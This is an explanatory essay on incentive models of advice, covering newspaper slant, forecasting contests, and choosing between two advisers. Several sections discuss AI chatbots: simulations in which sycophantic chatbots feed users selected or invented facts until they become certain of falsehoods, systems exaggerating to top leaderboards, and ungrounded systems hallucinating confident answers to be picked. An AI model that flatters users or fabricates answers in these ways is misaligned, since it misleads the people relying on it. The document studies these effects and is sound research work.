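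The papers go this far to avoid a price war. If they were similar, readers in the middle would switch for a small discount, and both would have to charge less. By moving apart, each paper loses some readers in the middle but can charge the rest more. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that a single owner of two papers would have no reason to go beyond its readers' views. The result also requires readers in the middle to value news enough to keep buying it. If readers' beliefs are spread too widely for that, the papers stay closer together.

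A newspaper prints one edition for all its readers, but a chatbot can answer each user differently. With each user, it has only one belief to cater to, much as a newspaper does when all its readers share a belief. If the model carries over, competition between chatbots would lower their prices without reducing their slant. It would probably not push their answers beyond what users already believe, because newspapers did that in the model only when they had to divide up an audience with one edition each.

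### Reading both sides

Mullainathan and Shleifer illustrate slant with two imaginary reports of a rise in US unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate of 6.3% and quotes a gloomy economist. The other, headlined "Turnaround in Sight", says that unemployment inched up by 0.2% and quotes an optimistic strategist. Both are accurate, but the first leaves out the earlier rate and the second leaves out the level. Anyone who reads both can work out the old and new rates.

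Mullainathan and Shleifer's model treats news as a list of favorable and unfavorable facts. A newspaper slants upward by dropping some unfavorable facts and downward by dropping some favorable ones, but it never invents any. When two papers slant in opposite directions, each prints what the other leaves out, so a reader of both gets the full list. When both slant the same way, the more slanted paper adds nothing to what the other prints. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore conclude that diversity among readers matters more for accuracy than competition does, because diverse readers give papers a reason to slant in opposite directions.

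Reading both papers fully corrects the slant only if they start from the same facts and choose what to drop by the same rule. If one paper includes only some of the facts the other drops, reading both corrects only part of the slant. But a user who consults two chatbots may not get opposite slants, because both can adapt to her. If she tells both that she suspects the pipe, they may leave out the same evidence for groundwater. She might do better to ask one chatbot twice, in separate conversations, once as someone who suspects the pipe and once as someone who suspects groundwater.

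### Misleading a rational user with true facts

Leaving out facts can do more damage in a long conversation, because the user's beliefs affect what she says next, and what she says affects which facts she hears. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate this with a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. She starts out 50% sure of a claim that is true in the simulation, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more she believes something, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks up two new facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the claim and a 40% chance of counting against it.

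An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic one gives whichever answer most increases her confidence in what she just said, and in the basic version it may invent that answer. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

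Users rarely became certain of the falsehood when the chatbot was impartial. They did so significantly more often when even 10% of its responses were sycophantic, and half of them did when all of its responses were. A chatbot that always invents support for the user's view gives her no information about the world, so her first few opinions determine what she ends up believing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* proves that if a chatbot generates its examples from the user's hypothesis and she takes them as independent evidence, each user grows more confident, but users as a group get no closer to the truth.

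Chandra and colleagues then stopped the chatbot from lying, so it could only choose which of the two true facts to report. It then resembled a chatbot that looks up and cites real sources but has still learned to seek approval. False certainty became less common, but it still rose with the rate of sycophancy, and even at a 10% rate it was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

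In the model, each fact that points to the falsehood multiplies the user's odds on it by 1.5, and each fact that points to the truth divides them by 1.5. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, she has to hear 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones. With an impartial chatbot, her chance of ever becoming that sure is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

Now suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic but never lies. If the user voices the false view, it can support her whenever at least one of its two facts is misleading, which is 64% of the time. If she voices the true view, it can support her 84% of the time. At first she is equally likely to voice either, and 40% of what she hears is misleading, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But a few misleading facts early on make her more likely to voice the false view, which leads the chatbot to give her more misleading facts. Once her confidence in the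 truth falls below about 29%, she hears more misleading facts than accurate ones. If the conversation could go on forever, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood.

The chatbot in this model only predicts how the user will react to each fact and picks the one that best supports her latest remark. It has no access to the truth and no goal of persuading her of anything. Chandra and colleagues assume this behavior rather than deriving it from competition or training. They also give the user only one fact per round and no other source of information, whereas a real chatbot can present several considerations at once and a real user can look elsewhere.

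It is also unclear how often real chatbots behave this way. Chandra and colleagues suggest a rate of 50% to 70%, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. But according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, models in those tests abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The realistic rate of misleading responses may therefore be much lower, although in the simulations even a 10% rate did some harm.

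An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* shows that selected examples can also mislead real people. Its 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had three rounds to guess the rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each round they stated a guess, and an AI then gave them another sequence. In one group the AI chose sequences that fit both the rule and the participant's guess, so someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8, 10, 12. In this group 8.4% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers.

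When the AI gave sequences chosen to contradict the participant's guess, 14.1% of participants found the rule, which was not significantly better than with confirming sequences. The random sequences may therefore have helped because nobody had selected them with the participant's guess in mind. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had no special instructions about which sequences to give, only 5.9% of its users found the rule, no better than with the confirming AI.

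### What a warning can do

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic. She knows exactly how it picks its answers but not how often it flatters, which she estimates as the conversation goes on. False certainty was much rarer than with naive users. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the scale on the chart for warned users goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users.

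Among warned users, false certainty was still significantly more common with a chatbot that could lie than with an impartial one at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50%. It became less common from 60% onward, because constant flattery is easy to detect. A chatbot limited to true facts harmed warned users more than one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selective use of facts is harder to detect than lying.

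These remaining risks must be small. If the claim is true, a user who starts at even odds and understands the chatbot correctly can reach odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the rates of flattery she thought possible. Otherwise, her 99% certainty would be wrong more than 1% of the time. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase matters when a chatbot has a billion users. The warned user's caution also has a drawback, as it does for Egorov and Sonin's sophisticated user. If she concludes that the chatbot flatters most of the time, she discounts what it tells her and stays close to 50%, even when some of its answers are honest.

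A real warning would tell people much less than this user knows, and they might not want to act on it. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Both continued to spiral into delusion even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. In other studies they cite, some people who noticed the flattery became more skeptical, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable.

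## Why a contest for selection can push reports to extremes

In most of the cases so far, the homeowner had to choose between advisers without knowing which was right. Suppose instead that two advisers each state a probability that the pipe is leaking, the plumber opens the wall to check, and she then keeps the adviser with the better Brier score. Her opinion no longer affects who wins, so neither adviser gains by echoing it. But they can still gain by misreporting, because the report with the best expected score is not always the one most likely to beat a rival.

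### Two advisers who both believe 70%

Suppose both advisers estimate a 70% chance that the pipe is leaking, and each has the other's estimate. If both report 70%, they tie and each wins half the time. If one reports 80% instead, it scores better whenever the pipe is leaking, so it wins 70% of the time. The other can respond with 90%, the first with 95%, and so on until both report 100%. They then tie again, and neither can gain by reporting a lower figure, because it would then win only if the pipe were sound, which has a 30% chance.

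Each adviser still wins half the time, as it would if both were honest, but its expected Brier penalty has risen from 0.21 to 0.30. The homeowner loses more, because the same reasoning leads the advisers to report 100% whether they believe 51% or 99%, and she learns only which cause they think is more likely.

This can happen even when the advisers disagree. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes 90%. If both report honestly, the forecaster who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

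Exaggeration also makes it harder to tell a knowledgeable adviser from an ignorant one. Suppose one adviser knows that the probability is 70%, while the other has no evidence and believes 50%. If both were honest, the informed adviser would win 70% of the time. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) work out the equilibrium for this kind of contest in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In that equilibrium, both advisers claim certainty, the informed one about the likelier cause and the ignorant one about a cause it picks at random. The informed adviser then wins only 60% of the time.

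### Why a larger field splits

If ten advisers all believed 70% and all reported 100%, each would win a tenth of the time. One that switched to 0% would win alone whenever the pipe was sound, which is 30% of the time. The contest settles down when seven advisers report 100% and three report 0%. Each then wins a tenth of the time, and an adviser that changed sides would win less often: 7.5% of the time if it moved to 0%, or 8.75% if it moved to 100%. Three of the ten are now certain of something they think is probably false. (The newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model also moved apart, but they did so to avoid a price war.)

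An honest adviser may have no chance of winning against competitors who give more extreme answers. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three forecasters and an event whose true probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is right about the probability, but she never wins, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

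The ten reports still average 70%, so a homeowner who reads them all could recover the honest estimate. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) find in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* that when forecasters compete to estimate a quantity, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Honest forecasters all lean toward the information they share, so a simple average gives that information too much weight, and exaggeration offsets this. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averages in practice and can make use of honest reports. Either way, the benefit requires combining the forecasts. A user who keeps only the winner gets an adviser that may have won only because it exaggerated in the direction that turned out to be right.

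### The contest for the closest estimate

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, work out how far forecasters exaggerate when they estimate a number and the closest wins. They assume a very large field, in which those who tie for first place share the prize. All the forecasters start from the same prior, and each has a private signal. Let ν be the precision of the prior and τ the precision of the signal, where precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher value means better information. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the signal and the prior mean, in which the signal's weight is

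τ / (τ + ν)

Suppose everyone else is honest. A forecaster who moves slightly away from her honest forecast barely reduces her chance of being right, since that chance is at its peak there. But the other forecasts cluster around the prior mean, so by moving away from it she will have fewer rivals to share the prize with if she is right. She therefore gives her signal more than its honest weight. When her rivals do the same, the cluster thins out and there is less to gain from moving further. In equilibrium, the weight C on the signal solves νC² + τC = τ, so

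C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

This is always more than the honest weight and always less than 1.

In the earlier repair example, the homeowner expected a bill of $1,000, the adviser's evidence pointed to $2,000, and the honest estimate was halfway, at $1,500. In a large contest, C is about 0.62, so the adviser reports about $1,620. Advisers with weak evidence exaggerate most. When the evidence should get a weight of 20%, the contest raises it to 39%, but a weight of 80% rises only to 83%.

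When the adviser in that example cared about looking competent, it had an incentive to report $1,250, on the other side of the honest estimate. The homeowner saw the bill before judging the adviser in that case too, so timing alone doesn't explain the difference. But she used the report to infer how good the adviser's evidence was, whereas in a contest she has committed to keeping whoever comes closest to the bill. A contest therefore differs from the settings that produce pandering because she learns the truth before selecting an adviser and selects by a fixed rule.

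Both distortions depend on the prior. If the forecasters had no shared expectations, their forecasts would have nothing to cluster around, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honest forecasting would then be an equilibrium. They also note that a rational user can undo the exaggeration, because each signal leads to a different forecast. A homeowner who knew the value of C could work back from $1,620 to the $2,000 that the evidence suggested.

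In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) study forecasters who state probabilities and care about both their score and beating a rival. Such forecasters typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. This can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. For example, the two advisers who believed 70% would look overconfident if they claimed certainty and were wrong 30% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who adjusts for the exaggeration can still be well calibrated. But if forecasters report 100% whether they believe 51% or 99%, no adjustment can recover which they believed.

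### How much contestants gain by exaggerating

Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, runs a yearly contest to predict the games in the main US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf won it in 2017 with probabilities he had chosen to improve his chance of winning a prize. According to an interview excerpted on the blog page *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he modeled the games and his competitors' likely entries, simulated the contest 10,000 times, and submitted the pair of entries that most often put him in the top five. He estimated that his honest probabilities would have had a 15% chance of a top-five finish, compared with 25% for the pair he submitted. Some of that gain may have come from having two entries.

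A single bold prediction could have helped even more in the 2014 contest. One of that year's winners estimates in *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament* that predicting one first-round upset with certainty would have raised their team's chance of winning the contest from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. Like reporting 0% in the field of ten, backing an underdog helps because few rivals will share the win. It also makes results erratic. One team that picked upsets came third in 2016 but was among the bottom 15 in each of the next two years, so hiring it for its 2016 result would have rewarded a gamble.

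Professional forecasters seem to exaggerate too. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of company earnings forecasts that point clearly to exaggeration instead of herding. Jiang and Chen, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, find that analysts on average overweight their private information. They do so more when they have more to gain or less to lose, which suggests that incentives matter more than overconfidence. But competition to be the most accurate can't explain the whole pattern, because it would reward exaggeration in both directions. Analysts overweight their private information more when it leads to a forecast more favorable than the consensus, and may even underweight it when the forecast is less favorable.

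### Asking more questions

Luck matters less when a contest has many questions. Suppose the two advisers now answer a series of independent questions, each with a 70% chance of a yes, and the best total score wins. Both believe 70%, but one reports it honestly and the other reports 80% every time. The exaggerator scores higher only if more than 75% of the answers are yes. Its chance of winning is 70% with one question, about 33% with 20 and about 14% with 100.

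The exaggerator could do better by reporting 80% on one question and matching its rival on the other 99. The two would tie on those 99, so the exaggerator would again win 70% of the time. Rivals in a real contest rarely give identical answers, so one altered report would seldom decide the result. Still, a long contest can make honesty nearly, but not exactly, optimal.

Forecasters who know their standing have further reasons to misreport. Monroe and colleagues show that a clear leader can gain by hedging, which means reporting probabilities closer to 50% than she believes. In their example, the leader knows that the likelier outcome of each question has a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and report 50%. If she reports 90%, she wins when the likelier outcome happens on more than 70% of the questions, but reporting 70% lowers that threshold to 60%. Hedging protects her lead, although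 it lowers her expected score. Forecasters who are behind have the opposite incentive, so they exaggerate.

This disproves the common belief that forecasters always become roughly honest if a contest has enough questions. In the example, though, the leader gains very little from hedging, because with 32 questions she would win about 99.9% of the time by being honest. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters stay close to honesty if they are well matched and sufficiently unsure of each other's reports. They expect exaggeration to return in larger groups, where each forecaster has to beat the best of the others. One remedy they suggest is to reveal less about the standings during a contest.

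### Paying for the score itself

An adviser paid only according to its own Brier score has no reason to exaggerate. But many schemes also reward the winner. Suppose each adviser loses its Brier penalty, and the one with the better score gets a bonus. If both report 100% in the cellar example, an adviser that returns to 70% lowers its expected penalty by 0.09 but also lowers its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Returning is worthwhile if the bonus is less than 0.45, so a small enough bonus prevents the advisers from both settling on 100%.

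Even when the bonus is small, they aren't fully honest. If both report 70%, one that moves to 71% raises its expected penalty by only 0.0001 but its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Prizes in real contests can be large. Witkowski and colleagues mention Netflix's $1 million prize for the best algorithm for predicting film ratings and the "superforecaster" status that the Good Judgment Project gave its top 2%.

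A scoring rule can reward misreporting even when forecasters don't care about their rank. Good Judgment Open bases its scores on the Brier score, but *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the full scoring rule on that site and several related ones is not proper, so a forecaster there can sometimes improve her expected score by reporting something other than her belief.

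### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues show how to award a single prize without rewarding exaggeration. They first prove that the rule must involve chance. A rule that always picks the same winner from the same reports and outcomes has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities. At least two of those probabilities must therefore do equally well, so an honest report can't always be strictly best.

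Their solution is a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster gets a score of 1 minus her Brier penalty. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others)

These chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she can maximize her chance of winning only by maximizing her own expected score. Under the Brier score, she does that by reporting her true beliefs.

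If both advisers in the cellar example report 70%, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 80% instead, its chance rises to 52.5% if the pipe is leaking but falls to 42.5% if it isn't. Its average chance is 0.7 × 52.5% + 0.3 × 42.5%, or 49.5%, so exaggerating now makes it less likely to win. Reporting 100% lowers its chance to 45.5%.

The lottery's drawback is that the better adviser often loses. When one adviser knows that the probability is 70% and the other believes it is 50%, the lottery picks the informed one only 52% of the time, compared with 60% when both exaggerate in an ordinary contest. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other rule that makes honesty strictly best can do better with two forecasters and one question. With n forecasters, the lottery never gives anyone more than a 2/n chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 would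 have at most a 2% chance.

With many questions, the organizer can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Honesty remains the strictly best strategy as long as the forecasters regard the questions as unrelated.

This can take a very large number of questions. Frongillo and colleagues show that with n forecasters, the number required grows in proportion to n log n, whereas picking the highest score would need only about log n if everyone were honest. Suppose an organizer with 100 forecasters wants to be 95% sure of choosing one whose average Brier penalty is within 0.1 of the best. By their formulas, about 1,500 questions are enough to guarantee this if the highest score wins and everyone is honest, and about 440,000 are enough under the lottery.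 These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer may often be enough. Frongillo and colleagues also propose a compromise that needs only about log n questions. It still chooses the winner partly at random but favors high scorers more strongly, and it gives forecasters a reason to misreport only slightly.

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either rule, and they think one important reason is that organizers dislike randomness. They attribute the incentive to exaggerate to noisy outcomes. A 70% chance of a leak ends in either a leak or no leak, and both are far from 70%. If the homeowner could score the two advisers against the 70% itself, neither would gain by reporting anything else. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that scoring against the underlying truth can make honesty an equilibrium, using models in which honest predictions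 scatter evenly around the truth. Those models leave out the pull of a shared prior. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, that pull causes exaggeration even though forecasters are scored on the exact answer.

Nobody can observe the underlying probability, so Srinivasan and colleagues estimate it by combining the predictions of a forecaster's peers, giving more weight to those that fit the outcomes best. They then score the forecaster against this estimate. On real forecasting data, the method predicted later performance better than the standard contest did, but the researchers have not proved that forecasters do best under it by reporting honestly.

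### Which AI advisers face this kind of contest

An AI system faces this kind of contest if someone learns the truth and then selects the system with the best results. Forecasting questions meet the first condition once the events have happened, as do public leaderboards that score models on data with known answers. Srinivasan and colleagues treat these leaderboards as having the same incentive problem as human forecasting contests when the answers are noisy.

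Coding and mathematics tasks can also meet the condition if tests or proof checkers can judge the results before anyone picks a system. There is less room to exaggerate when an answer either passes or fails, although a system that is behind might still gain by gambling on a risky approach. If a developer rewards every answer that passes, regardless of how the others perform, there is no contest and this incentive disappears.

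Personal advice rarely meets the condition. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job will judge the answer long before she knows how things turn out, and she may never learn what would have happened if she had stayed. Raters and Arena voters also usually choose before anyone has established which answer is right, and so does the homeowner if she has to choose before the plumber arrives. Although she can't score the two reports, she can decide how to choose between them, for instance by favoring the answer she expected less.

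## How choosing between two advisers can make honesty pay

A user who favors the less expected answer can remove an adviser's reason to pander without giving it a reason to exaggerate. Hörner and Onuchic prove this for a user who has to choose between two advisers before she learns the truth. In most earlier models, such as Ottaviani and Sørensen's, advisers who want to look competent can't be fully honest. An adviser's payoff in those models depends directly on how competent the evaluator thinks it is. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, it depends only on whether the user picks that adviser, and she has some evidence of her own to check the advice against.

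### One adviser who knows and one who guesses

Suppose the homeowner asks two advisers what her repair will cost. One knows the exact figure and the other knows nothing. She thinks each is equally likely to be the informed one. They answer at the same time, and then she must pick one. She wants to pick the informed adviser, and each adviser wants only to be picked.

Hörner and Onuchic put the truth on a scale from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely. In the cellar example, −1 stands for $1,000, 0 for $2,000 and 1 for $3,000. The homeowner has a rough estimate, which can be wrong by up to a maximum error, e, in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. If e is 0.5, her estimate is within $500 of the true cost.

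With an estimate of $2,300, she could rule out any quote below $1,800 or above $2,800, but would have no reason to prefer one quote between those limits to another. We can call a quote plausible if she can't rule it out. Hörner and Onuchic have in mind simple facts that can expose a fraud. For example, someone who knows that Roman numerals had no zero can catch a fake historian who says otherwise, but learns nothing if he doesn't mention zero.

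Quotes further from $2,000 are more extreme, because she is less likely to find them plausible.

Suppose the informed adviser is honest, while the ignorant one picks a figure between $1,000 and $3,000 at random. The honest quote is always plausible. If the other quote isn't, the homeowner knows whom to pick. If both are plausible, her evidence fits them equally well, so each adviser is still equally likely to be the informed one, and she has a 50% chance of being right however she breaks the tie. But how she breaks ties affects what the advisers want to say.

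### Why splitting ties evenly invites pandering

Suppose she tosses a coin when both quotes are plausible. A quote of $2,000 is plausible whenever her own estimate falls between $1,500 and $2,500, which happens half the time. A quote of $3,000 is plausible only if her estimate is at least $2,500, which happens a quarter of the time. The coin toss halves these chances, so she picks the ignorant adviser 25% of the time if it says $2,000 and 12.5% of the time if it says $3,000. The ignorant adviser therefore does best by always saying $2,000.

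This can't be an equilibrium if the homeowner understands what is going on. An informed adviser would almost never quote exactly $2,000, so the homeowner would learn to reject anyone who did. The ignorant adviser has to spread out its quotes to avoid revealing its ignorance, and it will do that only if every quote it might give has the same chance of being picked.

She can arrange this by favoring the more extreme quote when both are plausible. With random quotes, both are plausible about 42% of the time, and she then picks the wrong adviser half the time. The ignorant adviser is therefore picked about 21% of the time overall, and each of its possible quotes must give it that same chance. Since a quote of $3,000 is plausible only 25% of the time, she has to pick it in 83% of those cases.

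| The ignorant adviser's quote | How often it is plausible | How often she picks it if she splits ties evenly | How often she must pick it when it is plausible | How often she then picks it overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| $1,500 or $2,500 | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| $1,250 or $2,750 | 36% | 18% | 58% | 21% |
| $1,000 or $3,000 | 25% | 12.5% | 83% | 21% |

Many ways of breaking ties produce these numbers. In the one that Hörner and Onuchic work out most fully, her chance of picking the more extreme of two plausible quotes depends only on how extreme that quote is. Let m be its distance from the middle on the scale from 0 to 1. When e is 0.5 and m is at least 0.5, the chance is

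1 − (1/6) × exp(1 − m) × (sin(1 − m) + cos(1 − m))

For example, if the two plausible quotes are $2,100 and $2,750, m is 0.75 and she picks $2,750 with a probability of 74%. This probability falls toward 50% as the more extreme quote approaches $2,000. For other values of e, she picks a plausible quote at the end of the scale with a probability of 1 − e/3, so a user who knows more favors the most extreme quotes more strongly.

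### Why the informed adviser doesn't exaggerate

The informed adviser could also exaggerate to get this bonus for extreme quotes, but it would risk failing her check. Suppose it knows that the repair will cost $2,500. A quote of $2,500 is certain to pass, while a quote of $2,750 will fail 25% of the time.

The ignorant adviser risks less by making the same move, because it had no idea whether $2,500 was right. Its chance of being plausible falls from 44% to 36%, a relative drop of about 18%. The bonus is just large enough to offset this drop, so it is too small to offset the informed adviser's larger one.

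Under the tie-breaking rule above, an informed adviser that honestly quotes $2,500 has a 77% chance of being picked. Quoting $2,750 gives it at most a 75% chance, and quoting $2,250, which is closer to the middle, gives it at most 71%. These maximums assume that she picks the informed adviser whenever neither quote is plausible, the case most favorable to lying. Hörner and Onuchic prove that even on that assumption, honesty is the informed adviser's best strategy whatever the truth is.

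An extreme forecast can win a forecasting contest by luck. Here, an extreme quote helps an adviser only if it fits the homeowner's own evidence, and an adviser that knows the truth has the most to lose by moving away from it.

### What the user learns

In this equilibrium, the user's chance of picking the informed adviser is

1 − e/2 + e²/6

and her chance of learning the truth with certainty, because only one report is plausible, is

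1 − e + e²/3

When e is 0.5, these are about 79% and 58%. In the remaining 42% of cases, she knows the cost is one of the two figures she has heard, but not which one.

A neighbor whose own estimate is never more than $250 off would have an e of 0.25. She would pick the informed adviser 89% of the time and learn the exact cost 77% of the time. Neither woman could have known the exact cost before asking, but after hearing the same two advisers, one is more likely than the other to know it. Hörner and Onuchic suggest that this could help explain why people's knowledge stays so unequal even when they have access to the same sources.

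The paper cites a survey in which Angelucci and Prat asked people to pick out true news stories from fake ones about the same events. Differences in people's social and economic background mattered up to ten times as much as whether a story suited their party. This fits the model if background is a good measure of what people already know.

By another measure, the less knowledgeable user gains more. The advisers reduce the average variance of her beliefs about the cost by

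e²/3 − e³/3 + e⁴/10

This is about 0.048 for the homeowner and 0.016 for her neighbor, on the scale from −1 to 1. The neighbor's figure is smaller because she was less uncertain to begin with.

Users are also more likely to learn the truth when it is unusual. The homeowner becomes certain of the cost 50% of the time if the repair will cost $2,000, and 75% of the time if it will cost $3,000. This is because a random quote is less likely to look plausible to someone whose own evidence points to an unusually large bill.

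### Why commitment and debate don't help

Hörner and Onuchic prove that the homeowner can't raise her chance of picking the informed adviser by announcing in advance how she will choose, or by making the advisers argue. If the informed adviser is honest, the ignorant one wins whenever she picks wrongly, so the homeowner and the ignorant adviser are playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such a game, the best rule she could commit to does no better than the choices she would make anyway.

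The ignorant adviser can also guarantee itself a 21% chance against any rule by picking a figure at random and insisting that it is the true cost. About 42% of the time, her evidence will fit that figure and the true one equally well, and she will then be wrong half the time on average. A longer debate doesn't change this, because the ignorant adviser can behave throughout just as an informed adviser would if its figure were true.

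Some debates make her less likely to pick the informed adviser than if both advisers answered at the same time. This happens when the advisers speak in turn, the informed one is honest, and e is less than 0.25. An ignorant adviser that goes second has heard the true figure, so it can give one close to it.

The result depends on advisers being unable to prove what they say. An informed adviser that could show the homeowner an invoice for an identical repair would have an advantage. Hörner and Onuchic leave open whether advisers could expose each other's ignorance by asking questions.

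She must also pick one of them. If she could commit to picking neither when they disagreed, she could identify the informed adviser every time by asking each to name the informed one. Both advisers know which of them it is, and the ignorant one would gain nothing by naming itself.

### When the ignorant adviser panders again

In the basic model, the ignorant adviser's quotes have the same distribution as the true costs, so on the whole it doesn't pander. Hörner and Onuchic find three changes to the model that make the ignorant adviser favor safer answers, but the informed adviser stays honest in all three.

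Pandering can do little harm when extreme truths are rare. Suppose bills near $2,000 are the most common, and the probability falls in a straight line to zero at $1,000 and $3,000. By Hörner and Onuchic's formula, the ignorant adviser then never quotes more than about $770 above or below $2,000. Its quotes leave out the most extreme 5% of bills and otherwise follow the true distribution. If the homeowner hears a quote outside that range, she knows it comes from the informed adviser. This pandering raises her chance of picking the wrong adviser by only about 0.2 percentage points, to just under 28%.

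Unequal reputations have a larger effect on what the ignorant adviser says. Suppose she starts out thinking adviser A is 60% likely to be the informed one and B 40%. If A is ignorant, it stays within $667 of the middle, while an ignorant B still uses the whole range. If she starts at 75% for A, an ignorant A stays within $333. A can be cautious because she favors it in a tie, so it mainly needs to avoid being caught. She still does better than when she had no idea which adviser to trust, picking the informed one 81% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

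The third change replaces her strict limits with smooth noise, so large errors in her own estimate are rare but never impossible. She therefore can't completely rule out any quote. The ignorant adviser still uses every quote, but uses moderate ones more often than an informed adviser would. The homeowner usually picks the more extreme quote, but picks the more moderate one if her own estimate is close to the middle.

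### A theory of hallucination

Hörner and Onuchic apply this to AI systems. The informed adviser is a grounded system, which has access to the document, data or tool that a query requires. The ignorant adviser is an ungrounded system, which lacks this access but can still write a believable answer. In their account, the ungrounded system hallucinates, or confidently makes up an answer, to be picked, because admitting that it didn't know would reveal that it was the wrong choice.

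The basic model predicts that hallucinations will have the same distribution as correct answers. Made-up repair quotes would vary as much as real bills do, so no single quote would reveal that its author was guessing. The theory also predicts that hallucinations will cluster around safe answers when correct answers are similar to each other, and that a system with a strong reputation will make up safer answers than a lesser-known rival. Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing these predictions by changing the subject of the queries or what users are told about which system is answering.

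These predictions are about how people's choices affect a system after its initial training. They don't cover errors the model learned from its training data. The theory also assumes that a system can tell whether it has the information it needs. A chatbot that recalls something false as fact is honest but wrong, and its errors won't necessarily follow the pattern that would best help it get chosen.

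The ungrounded system would also pander if a developer rewarded each system according to how likely the rater thought it was to be the grounded one. Two plausible answers would then have to earn the same reward, which has the same effect as splitting ties evenly. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, honesty depends on the rater choosing between the answers, because she is then free to favor the less expected one.

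### Who has to know what

Hörner and Onuchic extend the result to cases where the stronger adviser is imperfectly informed and the weaker one has a garbled version of what the stronger one knows. For example, one chatbot might have read a full survey of the cellar and the other only a blurred copy. Under a mild technical condition, the stronger adviser still does best by reporting exactly what it has seen.

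Real chatbots often have different information. One may have found a price list and the other a builders' forum, each with independent errors. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the weaker adviser could then have information about the true cost, and about the user's own estimate, that the stronger adviser lacks. The proof also doesn't cover more than two advisers. If the user has only one adviser and chooses whether to rely on it, an ignorant adviser may even favor extreme answers, because an extreme answer that passes the user's check is especially convincing.

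The user's knowledge also has to be sound. The homeowner's estimate may be imprecise, but it is right on average and she knows how far off it can be. Suppose instead that a common misconception made all her estimates $250 too high, and she still ruled out any quote more than $500 from her estimate. She would then rule out an honest quote 25% of the time. An informed adviser that knew about the misconception could always avoid this by adding $250 to the true figure, so it too would have a reason to pander.

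Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *‘Identify the Expert’*, tested how well people make this kind of choice when common beliefs are often wrong. They asked 600 people in England and Wales ten economics questions with two possible answers each. After answering each question, participants saw the answers of two computerized advisers. The Expert always gave the answer that academic economists agreed on. The Populist gave the most popular answer from an earlier survey, which was right on four of the ten questions. Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They then picked one to answer the questions for them, and earned £3.15 if they picked the Expert and £1.05 if they picked the Populist.

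Only 32.5% of participants picked the Expert, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Excluding ties, about 85% picked the adviser that had agreed with them more often. Poor reasoning doesn't fully explain this, because applying Bayes' rule to each participant's own answers and stated confidence would have led only 28.5% of them to pick the Expert. Participants were often confident and wrong. On the hardest question, their average confidence was over 80%, but fewer than 30% of them were right.

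In a second version, participants also learned how many questions they had answered correctly. Since the Expert was always right, it agreed with them on exactly that many questions. Most of them could therefore have identified it with certainty, but only 42% picked it. In a third version, participants saw another person's answers and score instead of their own, and 34% picked the Expert. This suggests that pride in their own answers wasn't the main reason participants failed to pick it.

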